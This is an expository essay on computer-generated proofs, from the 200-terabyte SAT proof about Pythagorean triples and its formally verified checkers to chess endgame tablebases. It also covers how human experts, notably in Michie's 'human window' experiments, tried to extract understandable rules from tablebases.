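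The program produced exactly a million cubes, each with between 12 and 49 assumptions. It then split each cube again, into billions of smaller cases in total. The work took about two days on 800 processor cores of the Stampede supercomputer in Texas. Splitting the problem took 21,900 processor-hours, more than the 13,200 needed to solve the parts.

The complete proof has three parts. The first justifies the simplifications, the second refutes each of the million cubes, and the third shows that the cubes cover every possibility. The third part rules out omissions like the two graphs the Flyspeck team found missing from a draft.

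The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Someone reading ten characters a second without a break would need more than 600,000 years to finish it. Compression reduced it to 14 terabytes, still too much to share easily, so Heule and colleagues published 68 gigabytes of data that record how the program split the problem. With this file, a solver can recreate the proof in about 13,000 processor-hours, and checking it takes another 16,000. The file saves people the search for good places to split, but they have to solve the parts again, which makes it a less convenient certificate than the two factors of 8051, which anyone can multiply.

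### A checker that comes with its own proof

Heule and colleagues checked their proof with an ordinary program, which could have contained a bug. In *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016) repeated the check with a program they had proved correct in Coq.

Cruz-Filipe and colleagues first simplified the checker's task. Much of the work in checking a learned clause is finding which earlier clause forces the next color. They had an ordinary program find these clauses in advance and list them in order, so that the checker only had to follow the list. A complete checker of this kind takes 25 lines of Python. They wrote their version in Coq and proved that whenever it accepts a proof, the clauses have no solution. Coq then translated it into a program that could run on its own. The theorem holds whatever lists the checker receives, so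 a mistake in preparing them could make it reject a good proof but not accept a bad one.

With the added lists, the proof grew to 389 terabytes. Recreating it took 508 processor-days, preparing the lists took 871, and checking the proof took 2,608. The checker confirmed that each of the million cubes was impossible and that together they covered every case.

Nobody had yet formally proved that the clauses correctly expressed the problem about triples, although a person could read the 19-line program that generated them. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2017), in *Formally Proving the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Conjecture*, defined colorings and Pythagorean triples in Coq and proved that any successful coloring of the whole numbers would satisfy the clauses. They also proved that the simplifications and the method of splitting into cubes were sound.

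Unverified, hand-written code connects these formal results. It distributed the cubes among the machines so that the million checks could run in parallel, and people have to trust that it left none out. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp could have included this step in the formal proof, but the resulting program could not have run in parallel and would have needed several years. People also have to trust Coq, its translation of the checker, the compiler and the hardware, but not the SAT solvers, which did the most complicated work.

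Heule applied the same approach to a larger problem, Schur number five. The problem is to find the largest n for which the numbers from 1 to n can be colored with five colors without a one-color solution of a + b = c. Issai Schur proved in 1917 that there is a limit for any number of colors, and mathematicians knew that the limits for one to four colors were 1, 4, 13 and 44. Heule proved that the limit for five is 160. A solver can find a coloring of the first 160 numbers in less than a minute, but showing that none exists for 161 took more than 14 processor-years.

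The proof fills two petabytes, ten times the size of the triples proof. A checker that had itself been proved correct in another proof assistant, ACL2, needed 36 processor-years to check it. Heule concluded that people can now validate any result from a SAT solver, however large. In practice the limit is computing time, since here the check took more than twice as long as solving the problem.

The limit for six colors is still unknown. Heule gave 536 as the best lower bound, and *A new lower bound for the sixth Schur number* (2026) raises it to 537 by listing a suitable coloring. That list fits on a page, and a patient reader could check it.

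### Why 7,825?

All this checking does not answer the complaint that the proof explains nothing. Scott's *In mathematics, what counts as a proof?* quotes the mathematician Minhyong Kim, who said that mathematicians build theories "with the ultimate goal of understanding the mathematical universe". Heule and colleagues themselves described proofs from SAT solvers as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view.

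The computation does give a partial answer to why the colorings stop at 7,825. Once 2,520 is red, every successful coloring of the numbers up to 7,824 gives the same colors to 2,304 particular numbers. Among these, 5,180 and 5,865 are red, while 625 and 7,800 are blue. But

5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825²,

so 7,825 can be neither blue nor red. It is in the same position as 5 in the small problem. A person can check both equations in a few minutes, but only the computer search shows that the other four numbers must have those colors.

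Nothing about 7,825 itself seems to make it special. It belongs to seven triples, but *How Hard Really Is SAT* (2016) points out that several nearby numbers also belong to quite a few. The post suggests thinking of 7,825 as a tipping point, where the constraints have accumulated until no coloring can meet them all. On this view, there may be no more interesting reason why this happens at 7,825 rather than at some other number.

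Heule and Kullmann defend brute force even when it gives no such reason. They point out that engineers use SAT solvers to check computer chips and railway systems for faults, where knowing that a system is safe matters more than understanding why. This is a good argument for using the solvers, but it doesn't apply to the Pythagorean triples problem, which has no bearing on safety. For mathematics, they argue that ignoring every question with only a long answer would leave random gaps in what people know, and that the reasons some problems have no short proofs are worth studying in themselves.

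Heule and Kullmann also hope people will learn from the proofs by examining them as data. A checker can report which of the original clauses a proof used. For a computer chip, this may reveal that large parts of the design are irrelevant to a safety property. But they concede that problems like the triples one usually need most of their clauses, so the report gives little insight. In *Everything's Bigger in Texas*, Heule wrote that the proof's enormous size was not important and that a shorter proof would have been preferable.

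### Must there be a short proof?

Logicians can use methods that go back to Kurt Gödel to construct statements that fit on a line but have only enormous proofs. These statements are artificial, and nobody has shown that a natural one, such as the result about 7,825, has no short proof.

SAT problems give another reason to expect long proofs. If a set of clauses has a solution, the solution is a short certificate. Computer scientists believe that no method gives a comparably short certificate for every set of clauses without a solution, as Cruz-Filipe and colleagues note. But this belief concerns the worst cases, and the clauses for 7,825 could still have a short one.

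*The Science of Brute Force* calls a short, provable statement "alien" if it has only a very long proof. It excludes the four color theorem because people devised the list of cases in that proof and could in principle understand it. A result about Sudoku comes closer. To prove that a puzzle with a single solution needs at least 17 starting numbers, a program searched all 5,472,730,538 essentially different completed grids for a puzzle with 16 and found none. That is far too many grids for a person to check, but a computer can search them one by one. Even a computer couldn't check every case of the triples problem this way, and the proof exists only because a solver found a much smaller set of cases, in a way that nobody can predict or fully explain.

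Heule and Kullmann thought that somebody might find a short proof that a limit exists, but probably not a short proof that it is exactly 7,825. Something similar had already happened with another question of Erdős's, about how evenly a sequence of +1s and −1s can be balanced. In 2014 a SAT solver found the exact bound for the first open case, with a proof of about a gigabyte. A year later Terence Tao proved the general statement without a computer, but his proof did not replace the calculation of the bound.

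### A short proof in 2026

*A new proof of two-color partition regularity of Pythagorean triples* (Leng, September 2026) gives a short proof that every red and blue coloring of the whole numbers contains a Pythagorean triple whose three numbers are all the same color. ChatGPT found the argument, and Leng rewrote it with more detail.

The proof gives each red number the value 1 and each blue number the value −1. Let c(n) be the value of n, and let a, b and d be a triple with a² + b² = d². If the triple contains both colors, two of its numbers have the same color and the third is different. One of the three products below is then 1 and the other two are −1, so

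c(a)c(b) + c(a)c(d) + c(b)c(d) = −1.

Multiplying the numbers of a triple by any n gives another triple, so if no triple has a single color, the equation holds for all these multiples, and the averages of the three products over n must also add up to −1. Leng then averages again over a carefully chosen family of triples. Two of the three averages approach the square of the coloring's average value, and the third approaches another quantity that is never negative. Their sum would have to be both −1 and at least 0, which is impossible.

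The hard part is proving what the averages approach, which relies on earlier theorems about multiplicative functions, where the value at a product of numbers is the product of their values. But a specialist can read the whole argument. It also gives a reason that applies to every coloring. If every triple contained both colors, the colors of the numbers in a triple would differ more often, on average, than any coloring allows.

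*Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) notes that if the general statement is true, there must be a smallest number at which the colorings fail. Leng's new theorem therefore implies that this number exists but doesn't indicate its size. Only the 200-terabyte proof and its later checks establish that it is 7,825. Heule and Kullmann were right to separate the general statement from the exact value. In their 2017 article, they could still write that no ordinary mathematical proof was known for any form of the problem, which shows how little can be inferred from the lack of a short proof.

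With three colors, nobody knows whether a limit exists. Heule and Kullmann found a coloring of the first ten million numbers and thought people might never learn the answer. Leng's equation works only for two colors. *Pythagorean triples in level sets of completely multiplicative functions* (2026) reports a weaker result for any finite number of colors: some triple has a and b in the same color, and some triple, perhaps a different one, has a and c in the same color.

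Heule, Kullmann and Marek suggested that a limit might exist for every number of colors, but that the proofs might grow so quickly that no single proof covers every number. Leng first asked ChatGPT to settle the question for any finite number of colors. After ten hours it had found neither a proof nor a counterexample, and Leng asked for a new proof of the two-color case instead.

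## Chess endgame tablebases: how perfect play is computed and checked

A chess tablebase lists only results, unlike the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples, which is a series of steps that a program can check. Programs compute these results by retrograde analysis, working backwards from positions where the game is already over.

### A table that turns into a rule

The method is easiest to follow in a game where two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If none are left, the player to move has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last one. With one, two or three counters, the player to move can take them all and win. With four, the player to move loses to correct play, because every move leaves the opponent one, two or three. With five, six or seven, the player to move can leave four and win.

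| Counters left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | loses | wins | wins | wins | loses | wins | wins | wins | loses |

A pile is a win if at least one move leaves the opponent a losing pile, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent a winning one. These two tests are enough to extend the table to piles of any size.

But nobody needs to, because the losing piles are the multiples of 4. If a player facing a multiple of 4 takes k counters, the opponent can take 4 − k, which leaves the next lower multiple of 4 and eventually 0. Anyone who understands this can work out without the table that, for example, the winning move with 4,001 counters is to take one.

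Chess programs use the same two tests, but for the hard endings nobody knows a rule that could replace the table.

### Working backwards from checkmate

To find White's wins in an ending, a program proceeds as follows:

1. It marks every position in which Black is to move and is in checkmate.
2. It marks every position with White to move in which at least one move leads to a marked position.
3. It marks every position with Black to move in which Black has a legal move and every legal move leads to a marked position.
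4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until they can add nothing new.

The round in which the program marks a position gives the number of moves to mate. The program finds Black's wins in the same way. Hurd's *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases* gives an exact version of these steps, including the condition that Black must have a legal move. Without that condition, step 3 would count stalemate, where Black is not in check but cannot move, as a win for White instead of a draw.

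Testing every position in every round would be slow. A program can instead take back moves from the positions it has just marked and test only the positions this leads to, as *Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq* (2023) explains.

The positions that the program never marks for either side are draws. If White is to move in one of them, no move leads to a win for White, or step 2 would have marked the position. If White has any legal moves, they can't all lead to wins for Black, or the program would have marked the position as a win for Black. So at least one move leads to another unmarked position, where the same reasoning applies to Black. Both players can go on forever without either forcing checkmate. The pile game has no draws because every move makes the pile smaller.

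A capture leads to an ending with one piece fewer, so the program needs the smaller tables first. A pawn can become a queen, rook, bishop or knight, so the program also has to solve endings with fewer pawns before endings with more. Lichess' *Op1*, an announcement by a free chess server, gives the example of a rook and three pawns against a rook and a pawn, which requires solving 175 eight-piece endings. If the program considered only promotions to a queen, 8 would be enough, but some of the results would be wrong.

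It is also easy to stop the calculation too early. With a queen and rook against a bare king, White to move needs at most six moves to mate, and Hurd's calculation produced nothing new after that. But he had to continue for 16 rounds to prove that the table was complete, because Black can sometimes capture the queen, and mate with the rook alone can take 16 moves.

### No rule for the hard endings

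Some endings are simple enough to play by rules. In about 1915, Leonardo Torres-Quevedo exhibited a machine that played king and rook against a bare king and moved its own pieces. Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, notes that it followed rules rather than searching through all the positions.

Rules are much less reliable in harder endings. In 1987 Jaap van den Herik and colleagues computed an ending with a rook and pawn against a bishop and pawn. They didn't have all the smaller tables they needed, so they wrote rules to judge the positions the missing tables would have covered. Hurd and Haworth report in *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations* that another researcher found faults in both the rules and the results. They call chess "notoriously resistant to description by a small set of simple rules".

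Hurd's work gives a rough measure of this resistance. He stored winning positions as decision diagrams, which are like flow charts of yes-or-no questions about where the pieces stand. For two rooks against a bare king with White to move, the diagrams needed about 3 questions per 100 winning positions, compared with 52 for a queen against a rook. This doesn't prove that queen against rook has no short rule, because a player might describe positions in terms that such diagrams express badly. In *Lossless compression via two-level logic minimization*, Gomboc and Shelton (2020) used circuit-design software to turn endgame tables into exact logical formulas, but they aimed for compact storage and quick lookup.

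Following the best moves often doesn't reveal a rule either. *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* (Silver, 2022) describes a position where White is ahead in material and has a pawn two squares from promotion. The white king travels around the pawns to the right-hand edge of the board and then down to its own side, which takes 129 moves. It then goes all the way back up and across to the other wing, and White wins a bishop after 273 moves. A player can confirm that every move is legal and still not see what most of them are for. Players have searched the tables for methods they can use, but the tables don't contain any.

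### From four pieces to eight

The mathematical justification for retrograde analysis was implicit in a 1913 paper by Ernst Zermelo. In 1965 Richard Bellman proposed storing every position of an ending in a computer and working out the results. Ströhlein published the first computed tables in a doctoral thesis in 1970. In 1986 Ken Thompson produced the first tables for general five-piece endings with up to one pawn. Stiller then solved six-piece endings without pawns on a machine with about 65,000 processors.

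Each extra piece makes the task much larger. In *Number of Unique Legal Positions (NULP) in chess endgames*, Kryukov counted the legal positions exactly, treating mirror images and other equivalent positions as one. The piece counts include both kings.

| Pieces | Legal positions | Increase over one piece fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 125,246,598 | 340 times |
| 5 | 25,912,594,054 | 207 times |
| 6 | 3,787,154,440,416 | 146 times |
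| 7 | 423,836,835,667,331 | 112 times |
| 8 | 38,176,306,877,748,245 | 90 times |

A team using a supercomputer at Moscow State University released the seven-piece Lomonosov tables in 2012. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man later completed a free seven-piece set, Syzygy, in five months. revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* gives its size as 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position, less than the one bit needed to store a separate yes-or-no answer for each position. The tables can be compressed this much because their entries have many regularities, but these have not given players a rule like the one for the pile game.

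Nobody has computed all the eight-piece endings, but the physicist Marc Bourzutschky has found a useful subset that is much easier to compute. In these positions, a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither can get past the other to promote unless one side captures something, and a capture leads to a seven-piece ending that programs have already solved. Any other move leads to another position of the same type, so the program never needs the remaining eight-piece tables. The pawns face each other in 120 of the 2,256 ways to place them on the board.

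Bourzutschky and Lichess put these tables online, where they cover about 5.0 × 10¹⁴ positions and take up 63 tebibytes, or about 69 terabytes. Neither Bourzutschky in the United States nor Niklas Fiekas, who worked on the project in Europe, had a fast enough home internet connection, so the data crossed the Atlantic on three hard drives. The tables contain 1.3 percent of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in real games, because at least one pair of opposing pawns often survives from the start of the game.

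Lichess considers a full eight-piece set out of reach for now. In May 2026 de Man, who posts online as syzygy, wrote in *Tablebase suggestion* (syzygy, 2026) that his new program for eight-piece tables with at most one pawn was well advanced. But he also noted that the files would be very large and that it was uncertain whether anyone would use the program to compute the full set.

### Depth to mate and depth to conversion

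Most tables record a distance as well as whether each position is a win, draw or loss. With only the result, a player could keep moving from one winning position to another without getting any closer to mate.

Depth to mate is the number of moves until checkmate if the winner forces it as quickly as possible and the loser delays it as long as possible. Depth to conversion is the number of moves until mate or until a capture or promotion leads to a simpler won ending. The same position can have very different values in the two measures, so records in one are not comparable with records in the other.

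| Pieces | Longest known win, to conversion | Longest known win, to mate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 243 moves | 262 moves |
| 7 | 517 moves | 549 moves |
| 8 | 584 moves (reported in 2022) | No figure |

The seven-piece records for moves to conversion and moves to mate belong to different positions. Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found the 517-move win to conversion in 2006, with a queen and knight against a rook, bishop and knight. According to Rocky64's *Eight-piece tablebases*, the same position takes 545 moves to mate. The 549-move position has a pawn in place of the white knight, and White promotes it to a knight after six moves. ChessBase (2022) quotes Bourzutschky's objection that such preliminary moves inflate a record to mate. They don't add to the count to conversion, which restarts at each promotion or capture.

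The longest win to conversion had more than doubled from six pieces to seven, and some people expected more than a thousand moves with eight. The longest Bourzutschky found was 584 moves, with a rook, two bishops and a pawn against a queen and a pawn. He suggested that a crowded board offers more captures, which shorten the game. Since the eight-piece set is incomplete, somebody may still find a longer win.

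According to a note by Bourzutschky in the forum thread *How is work on 8-man tablebases progressing?* (2024), he found the 584-move result with his own program, and Konoval's program, adapted for a blocked pair of pawns, confirmed it.

### Why people believe the tables

Agreement between separately written programs is one of the main reasons to trust tablebases. The Syzygy tables give the longest seven-piece win as 1,034 half-moves, or 517 full moves, the same length that Bourzutschky and Konoval had found with other software. Eugene Nalimov and Christoph Wirth separately produced tables for up to five pieces, and both sets contain the same number of mutual zugzwangs, positions in which each side would do better if the other had to move.

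Such comparisons test only what the programs have in common. Wirth's software assumed that the winner always made the capture that ended a phase of play, so some of its distances were half a move too long. Comparing zugzwang counts could not reveal this error, because the counts depend on who wins, not on how long the win takes.

Programmers also compare the number of positions their programs find. De Man's new program found 20,322,111,804 legal positions with four knights against a queen, as many as Kryukov had counted. For a queen and rook on each side, their totals differed, probably because Kryukov had included positions where castling is still possible. Such a check can show that a program has skipped positions, but not that its results are correct.

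A consistency pass tests the results by comparing each entry with the entries for the positions one move later. If White is to move and the table gives mate in 20, some move must lead to a position where Black can hold out for only 19 more moves, and no move may lead to a faster mate. If Black is to move and the table gives a loss, every move must lead to a win for White, and the longest of these wins must match the entry. In a drawn position, no move may lead to a win for the side to move, and at least one must keep the draw unless the position is stalemate.

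The distances are essential to this check. Two bare kings always draw, because neither can give checkmate. Suppose a table listed every such position as a win for White. Every move by either side would lead to another position listed as a win, so a check of the results alone would find no error. Checking the distances would expose the error, because they must count down to a checkmate, which is impossible with two bare kings.

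A table with distances that passes this check is correct, provided that the checker applies the rules properly and the smaller tables are right. The table needs no separate certificate, because the check doesn't depend on how the table was made. But the checker still has to examine every position, and it may share mistakes with the program that made the table. Nalimov's check found faults in some of his tables before he released them, but 80 percent of its code came from the generator. If both programs moved a piece incorrectly in the same way, a table based on the wrong rules could pass the check.

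### What the formal proofs cover

Hurd avoided this problem for small endings by writing the laws of chess in HOL4, a proof assistant related to HOL Light. For example, a rook can move to any other square on its file or rank if no pieces are in the way. About 60 such definitions cover chess without pawns or castling. A person who knows the notation can compare them with the official rules.

HOL4 then proved that the tables for all four-piece endings without pawns follow from these definitions. The calculation took about five hours and nearly 83 million inferences in the kernel. The results agree with Nalimov's. People still have to trust the decision-diagram software, because the kernel accepted its calculations without deriving them.

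This method doesn't extend far beyond four pieces, because the diagrams compress larger sets of positions poorly. Hurd and Haworth thought that proving the table-generating program correct was more promising, but too much work for anything less than critical infrastructure. The 2023 Coq project proved such a program correct for a general class of games and tried it on an old Roman game in which three hunters surround a bear. In its current form, the program probably couldn't handle chess endings with more than four pieces.

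The large tables therefore rely on tests and comparisons rather than formal proof. This evidence is strong, but weaker than that for the triples proof, where a program that had been proved correct checked every step.

### Errors and omissions

Hurd and Haworth collected mistakes that people had made with endgame tables. One involved king and two knights against a bare king, an ending in which White cannot force mate unless it is one move away. Hurd's tables contain only 1,232 positions with White to move and mate one move away. A program called FEG missed the checkmates in this and other endings where the longest forced mate takes one move. Because larger tables depend on smaller ones, the error spread from 7 four-piece tables to 35 five-piece tables and then to many of Bourzutschky's six-piece tables before he noticed it.

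Correct tables can also cause mistakes if a program interprets them incorrectly. Some tables give the distance to the next capture or pawn move instead of the distance to mate. If White can capture a rook immediately, the distance is one move before the capture but may be eight afterwards, because White still has to give mate. A program that treats both numbers as distances to mate will avoid the capture and keep giving check with its queen. Checking the entries would not prevent this, because they are correct.

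All the large tables leave out castling. By Kryukov's count, castling is still possible in 0.159 percent of seven-piece positions, and Hurd and Haworth report that no player in a known game had kept the right to castle until move 49. But some composed puzzles depend on castling, including one in which White saves the game by castling on the seventh move. Programmers could make separate tables for positions where castling is still possible, since a player who loses the right to castle never regains it.

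### Endings that players had misjudged

Even with these gaps, the tables were reliable enough to overturn long-accepted judgments. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling published an analysis of two bishops against a knight, and players came to regard positions in this ending as draws. The chess writer John Roycroft questioned the analysis in 1972. In the 1980s two independent computer analyses, one of them Thompson's, showed that it was wrong and that the bishops could win positions players had thought drawn.

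Players had considered queen against two bishops a draw since Alessandro Salvio's work in 1634. Giovanni Lolli agreed in 1763, and this view lasted until Thompson found a win that takes 71 moves. Lolli had also found the only position in this ending where White draws if it is White's turn and wins if it is Black's, and the computer confirmed his result.

Other analysts were more accurate than their successors thought. In the early 1900s Friedrich Amelung, a chess writer from Riga, claimed that a rook and bishop win against two knights. Max Euwe, a mathematician and world champion, rejected this in 1940. After analyzing six-piece endings by computer, Stiller called for a new appreciation of Amelung's accuracy.

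The tables also exposed mistakes in composed puzzles. Silver describes one where a critic claimed to have found a second way for White to draw. Bourzutschky showed that this alternative probably loses. The original solution was also wrong. It ends in stalemate after Black captures a queen, but the eight-piece tables show that Black can decline the queen and win.

### The fifty-move rule

Some of the wins in the tables are impossible under the normal rules of chess, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Ruy López discussed a fifty-move rule in 1561. The rule stops games from continuing forever when neither player can make progress, but some winning positions take longer than fifty moves to win. Alfred Crosskill argued in 1864 that a rook and bishop sometimes need more than fifty moves to beat a rook, and Thompson's tables later confirmed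 this. In 1934 Alexei Troitzky showed that the same is true of two knights against a pawn.

Chess officials responded by allowing more moves in certain endings. *Chess Endgame News* gives the example of a game between Ivan Nikolić and Goran Arsović, which it lists as the longest then known. The game lasted 269 moves, the last 102 of them with a rook and bishop against a rook. The limit for that ending was 100 moves at the time.

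But according to Surf Wiki, computers kept finding longer wins and officials removed the exceptions, so the fifty-move limit applied to every ending again. An exception for every winnable ending would have had to cover wins like the 517-move one, which few players could hope to carry out without a table.

Tablebase programmers use the term "cursed win" for a win that the fifty-move rule turns into a draw. De Man's table for four knights against a queen contains about 6.46 billion ordinary wins and 3.5 million cursed ones when the side with the knights is to move. The Syzygy tables take the rule into account by recording the distance to the next capture or pawn move, either of which restarts the count. A program using them may make a pawn move that seems pointless to a human player, but it will not turn a win into a draw by exceeding fifty moves.

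## What people managed to learn from tablebases

A tablebase gives the best moves in a position but no reasons for them, so people who wanted to learn an ending from one had to work out the reasons themselves. Strong players who thought they already knew how to win were the first to try.

### Queen against rook

A queen beats a rook from almost any starting position, and masters could normally win this ending against a human opponent. In 1977 Ken Thompson went to a computing conference in Toronto with a program that defended with the rook by looking up its moves in a complete table of about four million positions. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and the Canadian champion Lawrence Day repeatedly tried to beat it and failed. They wanted to know the ideas behind the defense, but Thompson couldn't tell them because he hadn't programmed any into it.

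The grandmaster Walter Browne then took up the challenge. With best play the queen needs at most 31 moves to win the rook or give mate, so the fifty-move rule left Browne at least 19 moves to spare. In the first game he conceded a draw after 45 moves. He then studied the ending and won the rematch, capturing the rook on move 50, the last the rule allowed. Some accounts date these games to 1977 and others to 1978. *Browne v Belle*, DavidMMIX's notes on both games, dates the win to 1978. The earlier date probably comes from confusion with the Toronto conference.

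According to these notes, Browne won through a series of zugzwangs over the last 16 moves. The best-known zugzwang in this ending is more than two centuries old. White has a king on c6 and a queen on a5, and Black has a king on b8 and a rook on b7. If Black is to move, the rook has to move away from the king, and the queen wins it with a few checks. If White is to move, the queen gives check on e5, then on a1, and returns to a5, which leaves the same position with Black to move.

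A player can remember this trick and the reason for it, but it is hard to reach such a position against a defender who never makes a mistake. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes how the future grandmaster Peter Leko, at 14, was sure he could win with the queen but failed against the computer. That night he worked out a method in his head while lying in bed, and the next morning he won flawlessly.

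Browne and Leko both played against the table, which exposed weaknesses in their knowledge. They corrected these by thinking about the ending. Neither needed to match the table's play, since a player can waste many moves and still win.

### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, thought the failure in Toronto pointed to a general problem with computer programs. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino explain his answer by comparing different ways of programming the same ending.

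One program contains only the rules of chess and searches possible moves until it finds a win. It is short and easy for a person to understand and check, but nobody could carry it out. Even with only two choices per turn, a win lasting 31 moves by each side would involve 2⁶², or more than four billion billion, lines of play.

A table with a move for every position is at the other extreme. A person could look up moves in a printed copy, like numbers in a telephone directory, but would not learn what any move was for. No one could memorize the table either. Michie's *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* put the number of patterns a chess master remembers at well over 50,000, while Thompson's table had about 80 times as many entries.

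Some programs fall between these extremes. They group positions by features a player would recognize, or divide the ending into stages with their own goals, such as driving the enemy king to the edge. They need more memory than the bare rules and more calculation than the table. Michie used the term "human window" for the part of this range that people can both understand and carry out. A representation in the window is small enough to memorize and quick enough to work through mentally. The pile game's rule of leaving a multiple of 4 is well inside the window.

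Michie cared about this because people have to supervise machines. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a rolling mill under computer control and kept operators to step in if something went wrong. The operators could not understand what the computer was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when it was working well, and after learning to leave it alone they failed to intervene when they were needed. Michie chose chess endings as a laboratory for testing programs that people could follow.

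### Roycroft and the two bishops

John Roycroft was a natural person to test. He had questioned the old verdict on two bishops against a knight and suggested that Thompson compute the ending. He edited a magazine on endgames and had studied them all his life, though he was not a master-strength player. In 1980 Danny Kopec and Tim Niblett had already tested his claim to have mastered the won positions with a rook against a knight, and he played every move perfectly.

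In October 1984 Roycroft began a study of the two-bishops endgame with Michie's group that took about a year. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reprints his paper *Expert Against Oracle*, which describes the plan. First he prepared with any help he liked except the database, though he could use 12 lines of play already taken from it. The researchers then tested him against the database. Next he had unlimited access to it, and they tested him again. For any position, he could look up only the best moves and how long the win would take.

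Michie and Hayes-Michie concluded that he had achieved "at least partial mastery" of the ending but could not handle all of it, whereas his result with rook against knight was perfect. His own description of a 66-move win, the longest possible, shows where he had difficulty.

| Phase | What happens | Approximate moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | White frees a trapped king or bishop | 12 |
| 2 | Black retreats to a defensive formation near a corner | 14 |
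| 3 | White breaks up the formation so that Black cannot rebuild it in any corner | 8 |
| 4 | White gradually drives the black king to the edge | More than 20 |
| 5 | White wins the knight | 12 |

Roycroft could state precise goals for the first three phases. In the third, White has to reach one of only four positions. But he called the fourth phase "complex, fluid, lengthy and difficult" and wrote that no textbook contained it. Black often seems about to escape during this phase, and White's progress is sometimes extremely slow and mysterious.

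Stephen Muggleton, then a doctoral student, showed that at least the first phase could be reduced to simple rules. In the position he chose, a black knight shuts a white bishop in the corner, and the white king has to come to h3 to help attack the knight. He drew on Roycroft's commentary for four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the bishop could move and whether White could take the knight, and four kinds of move, such as bringing the king closer along a rank or file. A program combined these into a strategy using six sample sequences of play, then used seven more to learn how to deal with bad moves by Black.

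Roycroft found the result intuitively correct. It fits in the human window, but it covers at most 12 of the 66 moves. Roycroft had already understood that part well enough to explain it. Nobody supplied a similar set of questions for the fourth phase.

### Thirteen masters and a 71-move win

Michie and Hayes-Michie next studied the queen against two bishops, an ending they expected to be even harder. Roycroft sent one 71-move win to 13 chess masters and analysts, including the grandmasters Pal Benko, John Nunn, Jon Speelman and Jan Timman, and asked them to describe its main features. He offered his five phases for the bishops and knight as an optional guide.

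Only three replied, all on condition of anonymity, and they disagreed about the structure of the win. One found no phases, only recurring features such as sudden long queen moves. Another saw phases ending at moves 5, 24 and 60. The third divided the play into stages of 10, 33 and 28 moves and compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen.

The second respondent gave the fullest answer. He thought that any good player could manage the first 24 moves, which bring the white king to the center, but that the next phase might well defeat one. He recognized all the short maneuvers he had noted, including pins, forks and ways of passing the turn to the opponent. But he could not see how a player would find them in the right order, and he suspected that no organized pattern existed. He also doubted the phases he had described, asking "are they really there?" and wondering whether people invent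 them to teach.

Ten of the masters did not reply to the request for analysis, and Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity of the problem had overawed them. But the analysis was demanding, and busy people ignore such letters for many reasons, so the missing replies are poor evidence about chess. The three who answered had also seen only one line of play from an ending with about 30 million positions, after allowing for symmetry, and one of them asked for more examples.

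The second respondent did think it was valuable for players to have learned that the queen wins unless Black can reach Lolli's drawn position. A player who knows this will try to win where earlier players would have agreed to a draw, and may succeed without knowing a complete method.

### A rule that people could not see

A much simpler experiment showed that failing to find a rule is weak evidence that none exists. In *An Experimental Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Formalisms*, Muggleton, Bain and colleagues (1989) asked only whether a position with king and rook against king was legal with White to move. Such a position is illegal if the black king is already in check, the two kings are next to each other, or two pieces are on the same square. Anyone who knows how the pieces move can understand this rule.

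The learners saw each position as six numbers, giving the file and rank of the white king, the white rook and the black king. One example was

7 6 3 7 3 8: illegal.

The rook is on file 3, rank 7, directly below the black king on file 3, rank 8, so Black is in check. According to Michie's later account, people who had only such lines to work from found no meaningful pattern in several hours. Jane Mitchell, a professional statistician who could use any methods she liked, worked out a complete and correct rule in two days.

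Machines had trouble too. A program that learned decision trees, which sort cases by a series of questions, trained on 700 examples and was right 67 percent of the time, no better than always answering "legal". Michie and Michael Bain then gave it the 15 differences between pairs of the six numbers. In the example above, the rook's file minus the black king's file is 0, which means they are on the same file. The program was then right about 98 percent of the time, but its trees had 40 to 50 branching points and were hard to read. Another program, CIGOL, produced short, clear rules from 100 examples, and the best rule was 91 percent accurate.

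The experiment tested whether people could recognize legal positions, which is far easier than playing an ending well. Still, the people who failed were looking at examples of a rule that can be stated in two sentences, and they lacked a description of the positions that would have let them see it.

People can also use rules that they are unable to discover. In 1988 Michie proposed that a learning program meets the highest standard, which he called ultra-strong, if it teaches people what it has learned and they then do better than by studying the data alone. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues later tested this with definitions of relations in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. Participants could not learn the relation from examples, but they applied the program's definition correctly. Ai (2020) found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that explanations can also do harm.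 In experiments with simple two-player games, people learned better with a machine's rules if the rules stayed within certain limits on what a person can take in, but with rules outside those limits they did worse than people who had no help.

### Turning tables into lessons

The attempts that produced usable rules combined a computer's calculations with concepts that people supplied. Alen Shapiro studied the 209,718 legal positions, with White to move, in which White has a king and a pawn on a7, one step from promotion, against a king and rook. A program working directly from basic features of the position produced a single decision tree with 83 nodes that nobody could learn from. Shapiro then showed positions to a chess expert and asked what he would need to know to judge them. The expert named eight intermediate concepts, and the program learned a small rule for each.

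Under the top rule, White wins if White can safely capture the rook. Otherwise White wins unless something delays the promotion, a black piece controls the promotion square, White is in stalemate, or Black can prepare a skewer, an attack that drives away the king and wins the piece behind it. Further rules define the delay and the skewer. Endgame specialists who questioned the system thought it understood these positions better than they did, but it could only judge who was winning and did not teach anyone how to play.

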